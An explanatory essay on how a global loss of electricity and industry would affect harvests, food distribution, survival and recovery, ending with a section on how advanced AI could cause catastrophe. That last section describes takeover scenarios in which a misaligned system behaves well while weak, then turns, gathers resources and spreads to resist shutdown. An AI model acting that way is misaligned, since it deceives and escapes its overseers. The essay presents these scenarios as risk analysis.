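If power stayed off around the world, the next problem would be growing more food. Farms would run short of fertiliser, pesticides and tractor fuel, and many would lose the powered pumps that water their fields. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimated how this would affect the four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat.

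They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they gathered data on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, the use of machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted a generalised linear model, a form of regression that suits quantities such as yields that can't be negative. Its main equation is

ln(expected yield) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

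where each *x* is a condition such as the amount of nitrogen and each *β* measures how strongly that condition affects the yield. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 20% and losing nitrogen cut it by 30% (invented figures), losing both would leave 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the original harvest.

The researchers fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. They then applied it to two sets of conditions. In the first year after the disaster, farmers can still use what is in storage. The world's diesel stocks equal about 147 million tonnes of oil, and agriculture uses 111 million a year, so tractors keep running. Fertiliser and pesticide use falls to about a tenth of normal, and irrigation that needs powered pumps stops at once. People slaughter most farm animals for food, which also removes most of the manure.

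In later years, the stocks are gone. Farmers have no tractors, pesticides or factory-made fertiliser, and they depend on cattle to pull ploughs. With one animal for every five hectares, manure supplies only about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
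| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

A shortage of fertiliser hardly affects soybeans, because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields drop sharply once the tractors stop. Nitrogen is the most important input for wheat, and reducing it from the highest level in the data to the lowest cuts the expected yield by 45%.

Farm production would fall most where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their production, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use few industrial inputs now.

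The real losses could be larger. The researchers had no suitable global data on improved crop varieties, and they say this omission probably makes their estimates of the losses too low. Their method also compares places that use few industrial inputs today with places that use many. Farmers in the low-input places already have animals, hand tools and experience, which a grain farmer in Iowa would have to acquire quickly. The model was also poor at reproducing low yields, which is a significant weakness in a study of farming without industry.

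The model's estimate that rice yields would rise by more than 10% if farmers used no pesticides is hard to believe. The researchers also had no direct map of farm machinery, so they inferred its use from how farmers till the soil. These problems make the figures for any one crop or district uncertain. The general finding that harvests would fall by roughly a third to a half, rather than nine-tenths, is more secure because it holds across four crops with very different needs.

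### Would there be enough to eat?

Losing 40% of the harvest would not necessarily starve 40% of people, because a large part of today's harvest is never eaten by people. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues used this fact to make an optimistic case in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016). They assumed a worse harvest than Moersdorf and colleagues did, about 60% below the current global average, based on records such as Japanese rice yields in 1870 and American wheat yields in 1860.

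The paper then assumes changes in how people use the crop. Farmers stop giving edible food to animals, nobody makes biofuel, and waste after the harvest falls by half from its present 35%. Farmers also plant more beans and other legumes to put nitrogen back into the soil, and burn wood from landfill sites to use the ash as fertiliser. On these assumptions, farming without industry could meet 115% of humanity's food needs, according to the paper. Clearing forest, fishing from sailing ships and extracting calories from crop residues could raise this to several times what people need.

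The 115% figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's own numbers. The paper puts world food production at about 3.8 billion tonnes a year, measured as dry carbohydrate, and human consumption at about 1.5 billion. A 60% loss leaves 1.52 billion tonnes. If people waste 17.5% of that, half the present rate, 1.25 billion tonnes remain, or about 84% of what people eat now. The paper's figure is closer to what the harvest would provide with no waste. Meat and milk from grazing land might close some of the gap, but the margin of safety is smaller than the paper suggests.

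The newer yield estimates are more encouraging. According to the figures Cole and colleagues use, of every 100 units of today's world harvest, people eat 39, 35 are wasted, and about 26 go to livestock, pets and biofuel. The simple average of the four crop losses in the later years is 43%. If other crops fall by the same amount, 57 units remain.

Ending the use of crops for feed and fuel therefore frees 26 units, which offsets only part of the 43 lost. But a smaller harvest also means less waste. If people still waste 35% of the harvest, 37 units reach them, only slightly less than the 39 they eat now. Halving the waste would raise that to 47.

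| Harvest scenario | Units left from 100 | Eaten if waste stays at 35% | Eaten if waste halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, Moersdorf and colleagues | 71 | 46 | 59 |
| Later years, Moersdorf and colleagues | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Pre-industrial yields, Cole and colleagues | 40 | 26 | 33 |

The last two columns assume that no crops go to animals or fuel. To meet that condition, farmers would have to slaughter most of their herds within months, preserve the meat without refrigeration and send grain to strangers. If farmers went on feeding animals as much as before and biofuel plants somehow kept running, the later-year harvest would leave people only 11 units, little more than a quarter of what they eat today. Cole and colleagues examined what is technically possible and left economics and politics for future work.

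### Food in the wrong place

World totals also don't show the large differences between continents. The table below gives yield losses from Moersdorf and colleagues, along with estimates from Cole and colleagues of how much food each continent could provide per person and how much it has in store. Cole and colleagues assume that an average person needs roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day.

| Continent | Yield loss in later years | Food without industry (kilocalories per person per day) | Stored food (months) |
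|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48% | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 44% | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Europe | 44% | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| Asia | 32% | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Oceania | 48% | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| Africa | 26% | 1,800 | 1.7 |

(The yield losses for Asia and Africa are averages over both periods, which differ little there.)

North America loses about half its yields but still has far more food than it needs, so the nine-in-ten claim looks doubtful as a forecast of starvation. The storage figures are rough, because Cole and colleagues divided an estimate of world stocks between continents according to how much grain each one grows. Even so, a shortage of food would not explain 279 million deaths in a continent with stores for more than nine months and a harvest on the way. People could be cut off from nearly all of that food for a time, since most Americans live near the coasts and much of their grain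 grows far inland, but for 90% to die they would have to stay cut off for most of a year.

Africa's farms would lose the least, but it starts with less food per person and stores very little, so a modest loss there could do more harm than a severe one in Canada.

Cole and colleagues propose moving people to deal with these differences. Wind-powered ships would carry 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, and return with grain. They judged this feasible, with plenty of capacity to spare. The total, 440 million, can also be read as the number of people those two continents could not feed if food were shared perfectly within each continent but nothing crossed the oceans.

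Most of that number depends on one disputed input. Cole and colleagues assumed, based on wheat, that European farms now produce seven times as much as they did before industrialization, so Europe would lose about 86% of its harvest without industry. Moersdorf and colleagues put the loss at 44%. At that level, Europe would have about four times as much food as the table shows and could feed itself comfortably. The two studies nearly agree about Africa, so the estimated shortage there is more reliable.

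Trade might not make up for such shortages, because exporting countries would lose crops too. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models world trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. It averages the later-year yield losses from Moersdorf and colleagues for each country and reduces that country's exports by the same percentage. In the model, most countries lose between 25% and 50% of their imports. The groups of countries that trade wheat mainly with one another stay much the same, though a few importers, including the United Kingdom, Ireland and Iran, have to find entirely different partners.

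The researchers ran the same model for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which smoke blocks sunlight. In that scenario, most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their imports because the cold hit the main exporters especially hard. Infrastructure loss disrupts trade less because it spreads the damage more evenly.

But this assumes that ships, ports and payments still work. Jehn and colleagues say that they did not model the wider disruption from losing industry. They may also overestimate exports. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and sells 30. If its harvest falls by 40%, in the model it sells 18 tonnes and keeps 42, so its own people must eat much less than before. A government under pressure would probably keep all 60 tonnes. ALLFED points out in *Catastrophic risks to food* that famines often happen when there is food but people can't get it for financial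 or political reasons. The charity also warns that rich countries might hoard food after a global disaster.

Losing half the food deliveries would do much more harm than the change from the newer harvest estimate to the older one. In the units from the previous example, 47 are available with the later-year harvest and less waste, and 39 would feed everyone as well as today. If half of the 47 never arrived, the rest would feed only about 60% of people at today's level, and more than three billion people would have nothing. If every delivery arrived but the harvest were as poor as Cole and colleagues feared, there would be 33 units. Shared equally, these would let each person eat 84% as much as now. Many would go hungry, but most could survive.

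By the same arithmetic, hunger alone would kill 90% of humanity only if more than nine-tenths of the remaining food went uneaten. Production still matters, because without a surplus even small losses in transport would cause deaths. But whether the result is a hard year or billions of deaths depends almost entirely on whether the food reaches people.

The death toll would therefore depend heavily on how governments and communities behave. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which regions could best withstand global catastrophes. The research suggests that social strengths, such as trust and competent government, may affect outcomes more than the natural environment does. Australia was resilient to the widest range of disasters, but the reviewers thought even it would need international cooperation and trade.

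### The missing death toll

None of these studies estimates how many people would die worldwide, and no validated model appears to do so. To estimate this, researchers would have to combine work they have so far done separately. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport survives to carry supplies to farms and food to cities. Blouin and colleagues model how transport fails, but only for the United States. The trade study uses the new harvest estimates but leaves out the transport failures.

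Even a combined model would estimate food supplies but not deaths unless someone added the step from hunger to death, which depends on how unequally people eat, how long shortages last and which diseases spread. Water could be more urgent than food in a city whose pumps have stopped, since people die of thirst in days. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, concluded that people could meet nearly everyone's needs for water, sanitation, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. Like the food estimates, this finding assumes enough organisation and does not predict that people would achieve it.

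Independent checks are scarce too. David Denkenberger co-wrote the studies of supply chains, harvests, trade, farming without industry and non-food needs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had reached the same results. The most useful next test might be whether models of this kind can reproduce the deaths that followed when wars, sieges and the collapse of states cut large populations off from fuel and fertiliser.

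## Would civilisation recover after losing electricity and industry?

Even if a global blackout killed most people, its long-term importance would depend on what the survivors did next. "Recovery" can mean that people survive, that industry returns, or that the rebuilt civilisation is as good as the old one. These don't always happen together. Survivors might farm for thousands of years without building another power station, or rebuild everything under a brutal government that never falls.

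### Would anyone survive?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, wrote one of the few detailed analyses of whether a collapse would kill everyone. She considered three possible death tolls and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She did not consider centuries of stagnation or an unrelated second catastrophe, so her answers cover only extinction caused directly by the collapse.

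| Dead at the start | Other damage | People left | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major infrastructure damage and severe cooling | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Her examples are a pandemic for the 50% case, a nuclear war and nuclear winter for the 90% case, and a war with both nuclear and biological weapons for the 99.99% case. One commenter on the essay takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1 to 10% chance, and thinks that is too high. Her estimate rises by 10–20%, presumably percentage points, when the share of people killed goes from 90% to 99.99%. Late in the essay she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the 99.99% case, but this contradicts her summary, and another commenter thought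 it was a mistake. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

She calls this work a first step. She says she spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, an hour or two on conflict, and about an hour on whether scattered survivors would find each other. Her sources include popular books and interviews with experts. The words in the table are informed guesses rather than measured probabilities.

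She is optimistic largely because so few people are needed to continue the species. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even 1,000 is only one in eight million people alive today. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. The economist Robin Hanson, whom a commenter quotes, used 100 as his benchmark because groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas.

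As another commenter points out, biologists usually define the term more strictly, to mean a population that can also withstand natural disasters and bad luck. A village of 300 may have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet, but one failed harvest could still wipe it out.

Most city dwellers could not feed themselves from the land. Rodriguez acknowledges this problem, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on European explorers who died in places where local people had lived well for generations. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 men stranded in the Arctic, did not know how the Inuit hunted. But between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. She expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and supplies they need, which she thinks very likely means more than 50 million people. The commenter who made the most detailed criticism calls a tenth very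 low and says the right comparison is pre-industrial European farming, not hunting and gathering. The harvest studies support this view, projecting that farms without industry would still produce a substantial share of today's crops.

### Where a blackout fits

Global infrastructure loss matches none of the three cases, but for survival it probably falls between the 50% and 90% cases. It is milder than the 90% case in that it brings no sudden cooling, so farmers could keep planting where they do now. Nobody has a sound estimate of the deaths, but hunger alone would be unlikely to kill 90% of people.

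A blackout could leave survivors with fewer supplies than Rodriguez's cases, in which most of the deaths come first and the survivors inherit the food, fuel and medicine of the dead. She calls the time these supplies would last the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation. She roughly estimates that leftover supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year, but hundreds of millions or fewer for perhaps a decade. After a blackout, nearly everyone would be alive at the start and people would starve only once they had eaten the stocks, so the survivors would have a much shorter grace period than the same number of people after a pandemic.

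A HEMP might also ruin some of the vehicles and radios that she expects survivors to use to find each other, though this would matter only if the death toll were extreme. She calculates that if 800,000 survivors were spread evenly around the world in groups of ten, each group would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another.

A grid failure could also cause nuclear meltdowns, because some power stations depend on backup generators to keep cooling their fuel. The world has about 440 civilian reactors, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles. If every reactor contaminated that much, with no overlap, the total would be about 26 million square miles, a little under half of the world's land, and radiation would reach lethal levels in only a small part of that. Some places would escape almost entirely, such as Australia, which has one reactor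 and nearly 3 million square miles of land. Meltdowns would add to the deaths, but they could not plausibly kill everyone.

### The arithmetic of scattered groups

Rodriguez used a simple calculation to show how pessimistic a person would have to be to expect extinction. If survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each group independently has a chance *p* of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

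If 99.9% of people died, 8 million would remain. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance, it would be 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. With eight groups of a million, it would be 92%.

A group of 100,000 people is much harder to wipe out than a group of 10,000, but Rodriguez's estimates imply that survivors are more likely to go extinct if they live in a few large groups than in many smaller ones. In a world of 800,000 survivors, she puts the risk of dying out at no more than 90% for each group of 10,000 and no more than 80% for each group of 100,000. At those limits, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 5,000 for 80 groups of 10,000 and just under 17% for eight groups of 100,000.

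All these figures assume that the groups' fates are independent. She says that they would be partly linked, by bad weather across a whole region or by the distrust that a shared trauma might leave behind, and that her method therefore underestimates the chance of extinction.

Suppose there is a chance *c* that a single cause kills every group, and that each group's total risk is still 99%. The risk that remains from a group's own separate misfortunes is *r* = (0.99 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the chance of extinction becomes

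*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance of a cause that kills every group | Extinction with 800 groups | Extinction with 80 groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 45% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

A small risk common to all the groups hardly matters when there are 80 of them, because they were already likely to fail one by one. With 800 groups, a common risk of 1% makes extinction about 30 times as likely. The number of groups no longer offers much protection, because the chance of extinction is almost exactly equal to that risk.

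Uncertainty about how harsh the world would be has a similar effect. If each group's risk of dying out were 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance of extinction with 800 groups would be 45%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that conditions would be that bad should therefore put the chance of extinction at about 4.5%, not 1 in 3,000. These figures don't show that extinction is likely, because the 99% was not meant as a forecast, but they do show that the existence of many groups is a weaker argument against extinction than it first appears.

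The better argument is that few single causes could kill people on this scale. Ordinary natural disasters kill far fewer. In 1931, their deadliest year of the past century, they killed over 3.5 million people, just under 0.2% of the world's population. Severe cooling, a persistent pathogen or an AI system that hunted down survivors could reach nearly everyone. A lack of electricity also reaches everyone, but it doesn't kill farmers who never depended on electricity. The direct risk of extinction from infrastructure loss alone is therefore probably well below the risk in the 90% case. David Denkenberger, whom Rodriguez lists among the experts who share her view of sun-blocking disasters, said he doesn't expect extinction even then, but considers the chance non-negligible.

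### Would industry return?

Recovery would depend heavily on how long the power stayed off. In the first few years, most of the engineers who ran the old system would still be around, depending on the death toll, and so would most of the factories, mines and manuals. The engineers would have to repair a broken system. After a lifetime without industry, nobody would remember how it worked, and people would have to rebuild it from books and ruins.

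Repairs can be very fast. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez describes Hiroshima's recovery from the atomic bomb. The explosion destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of the city's buildings, yet some trains were running within about two days, and homes that were still standing had power again within about a month. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse no country could count on such outside help. Her examples from more isolated places are less dramatic. In wartime Bosnia, people put car engines in rivers to generate electricity, and Cuba spent years breeding oxen to pull ploughs after the fall of the Soviet Union threatened its supply of fuel and machinery. Both examples show that people improvise well, but powering a few lamps from a river is far easier than manufacturing a high-voltage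 transformer.

A collapse would be permanent only if every region lost its industry and never rebuilt it. A region with working hydroelectric dams and enough food might keep some industry going or restart it within a few years, then send parts and people to other regions. Australia, the most broadly resilient country in Jehn and colleagues' 2026 review, is a plausible place to restart from.

If the repairs failed, the survivors' descendants would still have big advantages over the people who industrialised the first time. They would know, or at least have heard, that engines and electric light were possible, and they would have modern crop varieties, enormous amounts of scrap metal, and machines to take apart. Books rot within years in humid places but can last for centuries in dry ones. Rodriguez estimates that at least dozens of libraries, and perhaps hundreds or more, would remain usable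 even after a nuclear war. A blackout would damage libraries less than a war would, although anything stored only on computers would be out of reach. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take at most a couple of thousand years.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill similarly concludes that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it might take centuries.

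She may be too optimistic about how fast the population would recover. She told Wiblin and Harris that after a 90% loss, it could return to today's level in about 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or about 240 years at the rate of farming societies. The second figure implies growth of nearly 1% a year, which is fast for people without modern medicine. Europe took about two centuries to regain its population after the Black Death. If half of all Europeans had died, the population doubled in those 200 years, and a tenfold increase at that rate would take more than 650 years. This is still short compared with the thousands of years she allows for the whole recovery.

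### What could stop it

Denkenberger and colleagues list several reasons why civilisation might not recover, including that people have used up the fossil fuels and minerals that were easiest to reach. Minerals are the smaller problem because landfills and abandoned cities are full of refined metal, whereas burnt fuel can't be reused. MacAskill thinks re-industrialising would be very difficult if coal became hard to get, which he counts as a further reason to stop burning it now. Charcoal can replace coal for many purposes, including smelting iron, but making it takes a great deal of forest.

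This objection is weaker for a blackout than for a collapse far in the future. Open mines and oil wells would still exist, and a smaller population would have more of the remaining fuel per person. The fuel would be out of reach only if people lost the skills and machinery to extract it, so recovery depends largely on whether repairs begin before then.

The climate might also be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years, because greenhouse gases already in the air would go on affecting it long after the factories had stopped. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that people take it up readily when the climate allows. But nobody established farming in the much longer and less stable period before that, so an unstable climate could make it harder for survivors to farm.

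Knowledge is a third weak point. People lived among Roman concrete buildings for more than a thousand years after Rome fell but made little use of the material, and Rodriguez dates modern concrete to only about 1800. Some isolated populations have lost even basic skills. She mentions a group of Tasmanians who could no longer make fire and had to fetch it from their neighbours. Most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher. In a large population, a few do better and keep the standard up, but a small population may have no such pupils, so each generation is slightly less skilled. But she also found many cases of people who obtained an unfamiliar technology, such as guns, and soon worked out how to make or improve it. Among people who wanted a technology and had some idea how it worked, she found only one failure, which involved a Cold War missile design that spies had stolen.

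These examples suggest that motivation and population size matter more than whether the books survive. At least hundreds of millions of people would probably survive the loss of infrastructure, far more than the number below which skills start to vanish in this way.

History is a weaker guide to whether an industrial revolution would happen again, because the only one began in Britain and spread from there. Song dynasty China made cast iron on a large scale and used water-powered textile machines some 700 years earlier, but did not industrialise. We cannot tell from one case whether Britain's success was likely or very lucky. People who already knew that industry was possible would need less luck, though nobody can say how much less.

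### A second disaster

The longer a recovery took, the more time there would be for another disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues mention a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, which a society without industry might not survive. This adds little risk for a recovery of ordinary length. Humans and their close ancestors have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, so the natural risk of extinction must be low. If it were 1 in 100,000 a year (a figure chosen for illustration), the total risk would be about 2% over 2,000 years and about 10% over 10,000 years.

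Rodriguez is more concerned about repeated collapses. A rebuilt civilisation could destroy itself again, and might do so many times before it learned how to avoid it. If each collapse had a 2% chance of being permanent, the chance of a permanent collapse over ten of them would be about 18%. Each recovery would also start with less fuel in the ground.

War is a more immediate danger. Rodriguez doubts that survivors who could barely feed themselves would manage to use weapons of mass destruction. One commenter on her essay replies that this protects them only while they remain helpless. As groups regained their technology, some might be able to launch old weapons well before anyone had restored treaties, command structures or a balance of power. The commenter also suggests that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a total one, since some groups would never lose the ability to launch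 weapons. Many blackouts would be partial. If a HEMP attack left part of the world with power, that part would still have armies and perhaps a reason for revenge.

Haydn Belfield's chapter on recovery in the book *How Worlds Collapse* weighs these possibilities. In a summary written before publication, he concluded that both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse were unlikely but could not be ruled out. In 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, which brings together the views of 13 experts, including Dartnell on how survivors could rediscover essential information. It is a useful guide to expert opinion, but not a new test of whether industry would return.

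### Would the rebuilt civilisation be as good?

Belfield thinks a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. The worst result would be what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

One reason to expect some damage is that people who seized food and defended it by force would have an advantage during years of hunger. Another commenter on Rodriguez's essay argues that survivors would live by scavenging, which teaches few useful skills and gives local warlords something to fight over. He compares this with the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap was sometimes more profitable than running it. Weapons would be much easier to find than working machine tools. Governments that grew out of such conditions might be harsh, and could remain so after the emergency ended.

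Denkenberger and colleagues describe how the harm could become permanent. If people developed AGI while they still held worse values because of the catastrophe, the AGI might keep society committed to those values indefinitely. But they add that losing industry would delay AGI considerably, and the bad values might have faded by the time it arrived.

The evidence on how people would behave is mixed. Sociologists who study earthquakes, floods and similar disasters find that victims mostly cooperate, and that looting and violence are uncommon. In her essay, Rodriguez doubted that this would hold after a global collapse, because the victims in those studies could expect help to arrive. In the later interview with Wiblin and Harris, she gave the disaster evidence more weight, arguing that people who farm together produce more than people who rob each other, and that robbers need someone left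 to rob. That is a good reason to expect cooperation within a community, but a weaker reason to expect it between communities. A high level of cooperation within a community is also compatible with a well-organised tyranny.

The Black Death shows that even terrible losses can improve some institutions. With so many workers dead, the survivors could demand higher wages and more rights, and by one account the laws that barred poor people from wearing certain fabrics disappeared. Historians disagree about how large and lasting these effects were. Medieval Europe also kept its farms, churches and governments throughout, whereas a blackout might leave survivors with plenty of land but no functioning state.

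Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be better or worse than today's depends partly on how good today's values are and how they arose. If the current level of democracy and concern for strangers was lucky, starting again would probably produce something worse, but if prosperous societies usually reach it, a rebuilt civilisation would tend to reach it too. If present values are poor compared with what is possible, a fresh start could even be an improvement. Nobody knows which of these is true. The answer matters less if recovery is quick, because people who restored the grid after ten years would keep most of their old culture, while people who did so after a thousand years might share very little of it.

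The three answers can be combined in one sum. Let *e* be the chance of extinction, *s* the chance that people survive but industry never returns, and *d* the average share of humanity's potential that is lost if industry does return but the new civilisation is worse. Counting extinction and permanent collapse as total losses, the expected loss is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*s* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)*d*

With invented figures of 0.1% for *e*, 1% for *s* and 5% for *d*, the total is about 6%. Doubling the chance of extinction would add less than 0.1 percentage points, and doubling the chance of permanent collapse would add about 1 point. Doubling the loss from worse values would add nearly 5 points, because that loss applies to almost every future in which people recover. If *d* were only 0.5%, permanent collapse would matter more.

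Humanity would almost certainly survive the loss of electricity and industry, so survival is a less important question than whether industry would return and how good the rebuilt civilisation would be. For someone who counts only unrecoverable collapse, the main question is whether industry would return. But an assessment of all the long-term value at stake depends most on how good the rebuilt civilisation would be, unless the expected loss from worse values and institutions is smaller than the expected loss from permanent collapse. Researchers have the least evidence about how good that civilisation would be, and they disagree about whether a collapse would make values and institutions worse at all.

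## How could advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and could people recover from it?

A capable AI system might interfere with people's efforts to recover from a catastrophe, whereas a solar storm passes within days and cannot interfere with grid repairs. If human recovery threatened its goals, the system could look for survivors, stop them from rebuilding, or keep control of the world indefinitely. This is the main reason people might never recover from an AI catastrophe, although they would probably recover from a blackout. The reasoning fits some AI catastrophes much better than others, and it depends on premises that nobody has established.

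Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three claims that people often treat as one: that an AI system does harm, that the harm spreads around the world, and that humanity never recovers. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Their paper, which appeared in October 2026, is a conceptual preprint and estimates no probabilities, but it shows how the risks would add up. In simplified notation,

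existential risk from AI = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *R*

where *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, and *R* is the chance of a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe. With invented figures of 10% for *p*, 80% for *Q* and 3% for *R*, the first part is 2% and the total is 5%. For a loss of electricity, *R* is practically zero, because a blackout can ruin humanity's future only by being a disaster first. For AI, *R* could be the larger part, since people might lose control of their future while living comfortably.

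### A system that takes power and keeps it

The best-known route to catastrophe starts with misalignment and rests on two ideas, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains before proposing an alternative. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

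A takeover might begin when developers train a system that has goals they didn't intend, and fail to notice in testing. The system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it. Once it has enough ability and access, it stops cooperating, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. It acquires money, computers and control of machinery, and each gain makes the next one easier. By the time people try to shut it down, it is running in too many places for them to succeed. It could then kill people, rule them, or gradually take the land and energy they need to live.

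An AI system could seek power without being conscious or hating anyone. But even if power would be useful to a system, the system might not seize it. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical work showing that, in some models of decision-making, the best strategies tend to keep options open or gain power, but a trained system may never learn those strategies. A system that only has to finish a task by a deadline would also have much less use for control of the world than one with an open-ended goal.

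### People who use AI for mass harm

Grey and Segerie worry that misuse of AI could let one determined person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, such as creating a new pathogen.

Recovery from an attack like this would usually resemble recovery from other disasters, because a pathogen can't plan and the AI system that helped to design it would have no reason to interfere with the survivors. The attackers might want to continue the attack, but they would also need food and electricity.

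People would find it harder to recover if a small group used AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, and dictators eventually die. AI systems that did these jobs might never refuse, and a ruler could instruct them to enforce the same laws after his death. Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk from AI. An AI system perfectly aligned with such a regime's ruler could still act against everyone else.

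### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control with no takeover, no attack and no sudden jump in AI's abilities. It observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also, less obviously, because these institutions need people to function. A government that depends on taxing workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, but it would have much less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits.

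The economy currently depends heavily on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that income would stop reaching workers, who would then have less influence over what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to drive this change. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face taxes and safety rules for human workers that hardly apply to AI. Finally, people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. This could make the change hard to reverse, because people who later wanted to take the work back might no longer know how to do it.

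Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and think the absolute kind could end in extinction. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000, but people receive only 100. They are richer than before but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 60% to 10% and other interests decide what most of the economy is for. If competition from AI systems for land and energy also triples the price of necessities, those 100 units buy only as many necessities as 33 used to. People are then absolutely disempowered, because they are poorer than they were in the smaller economy. If prices keep rising, they may be unable to afford food.

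Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. They also argue that people would struggle to stop the process even if they noticed it, because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and anyone who resisted would lose out to those who didn't. This second argument is convincing for companies in a competitive market, but less so for a large country, which could put up with slower growth for a long time and would still have elections and an army while the change was under way.

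The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

The paper's most important point about recovery is that even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people. This gave those people some influence, and a system eventually collapsed if it couldn't meet their basic needs. Institutions that ran on AI could fail people without collapsing, and there would be no obvious disaster to make people act before they lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

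### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh divides the routes another way, into decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Ord thinks every true existential catastrophe must be of this kind. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller problems gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

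In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news and images have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have been existential on its own.

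A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligence that has access to almost everything and becomes harder to stop with each success. An accumulative catastrophe involves many AI systems, none of them necessarily very powerful, whose effects spread through particular parts of society and reinforce each other. Society may partly recover along the way.

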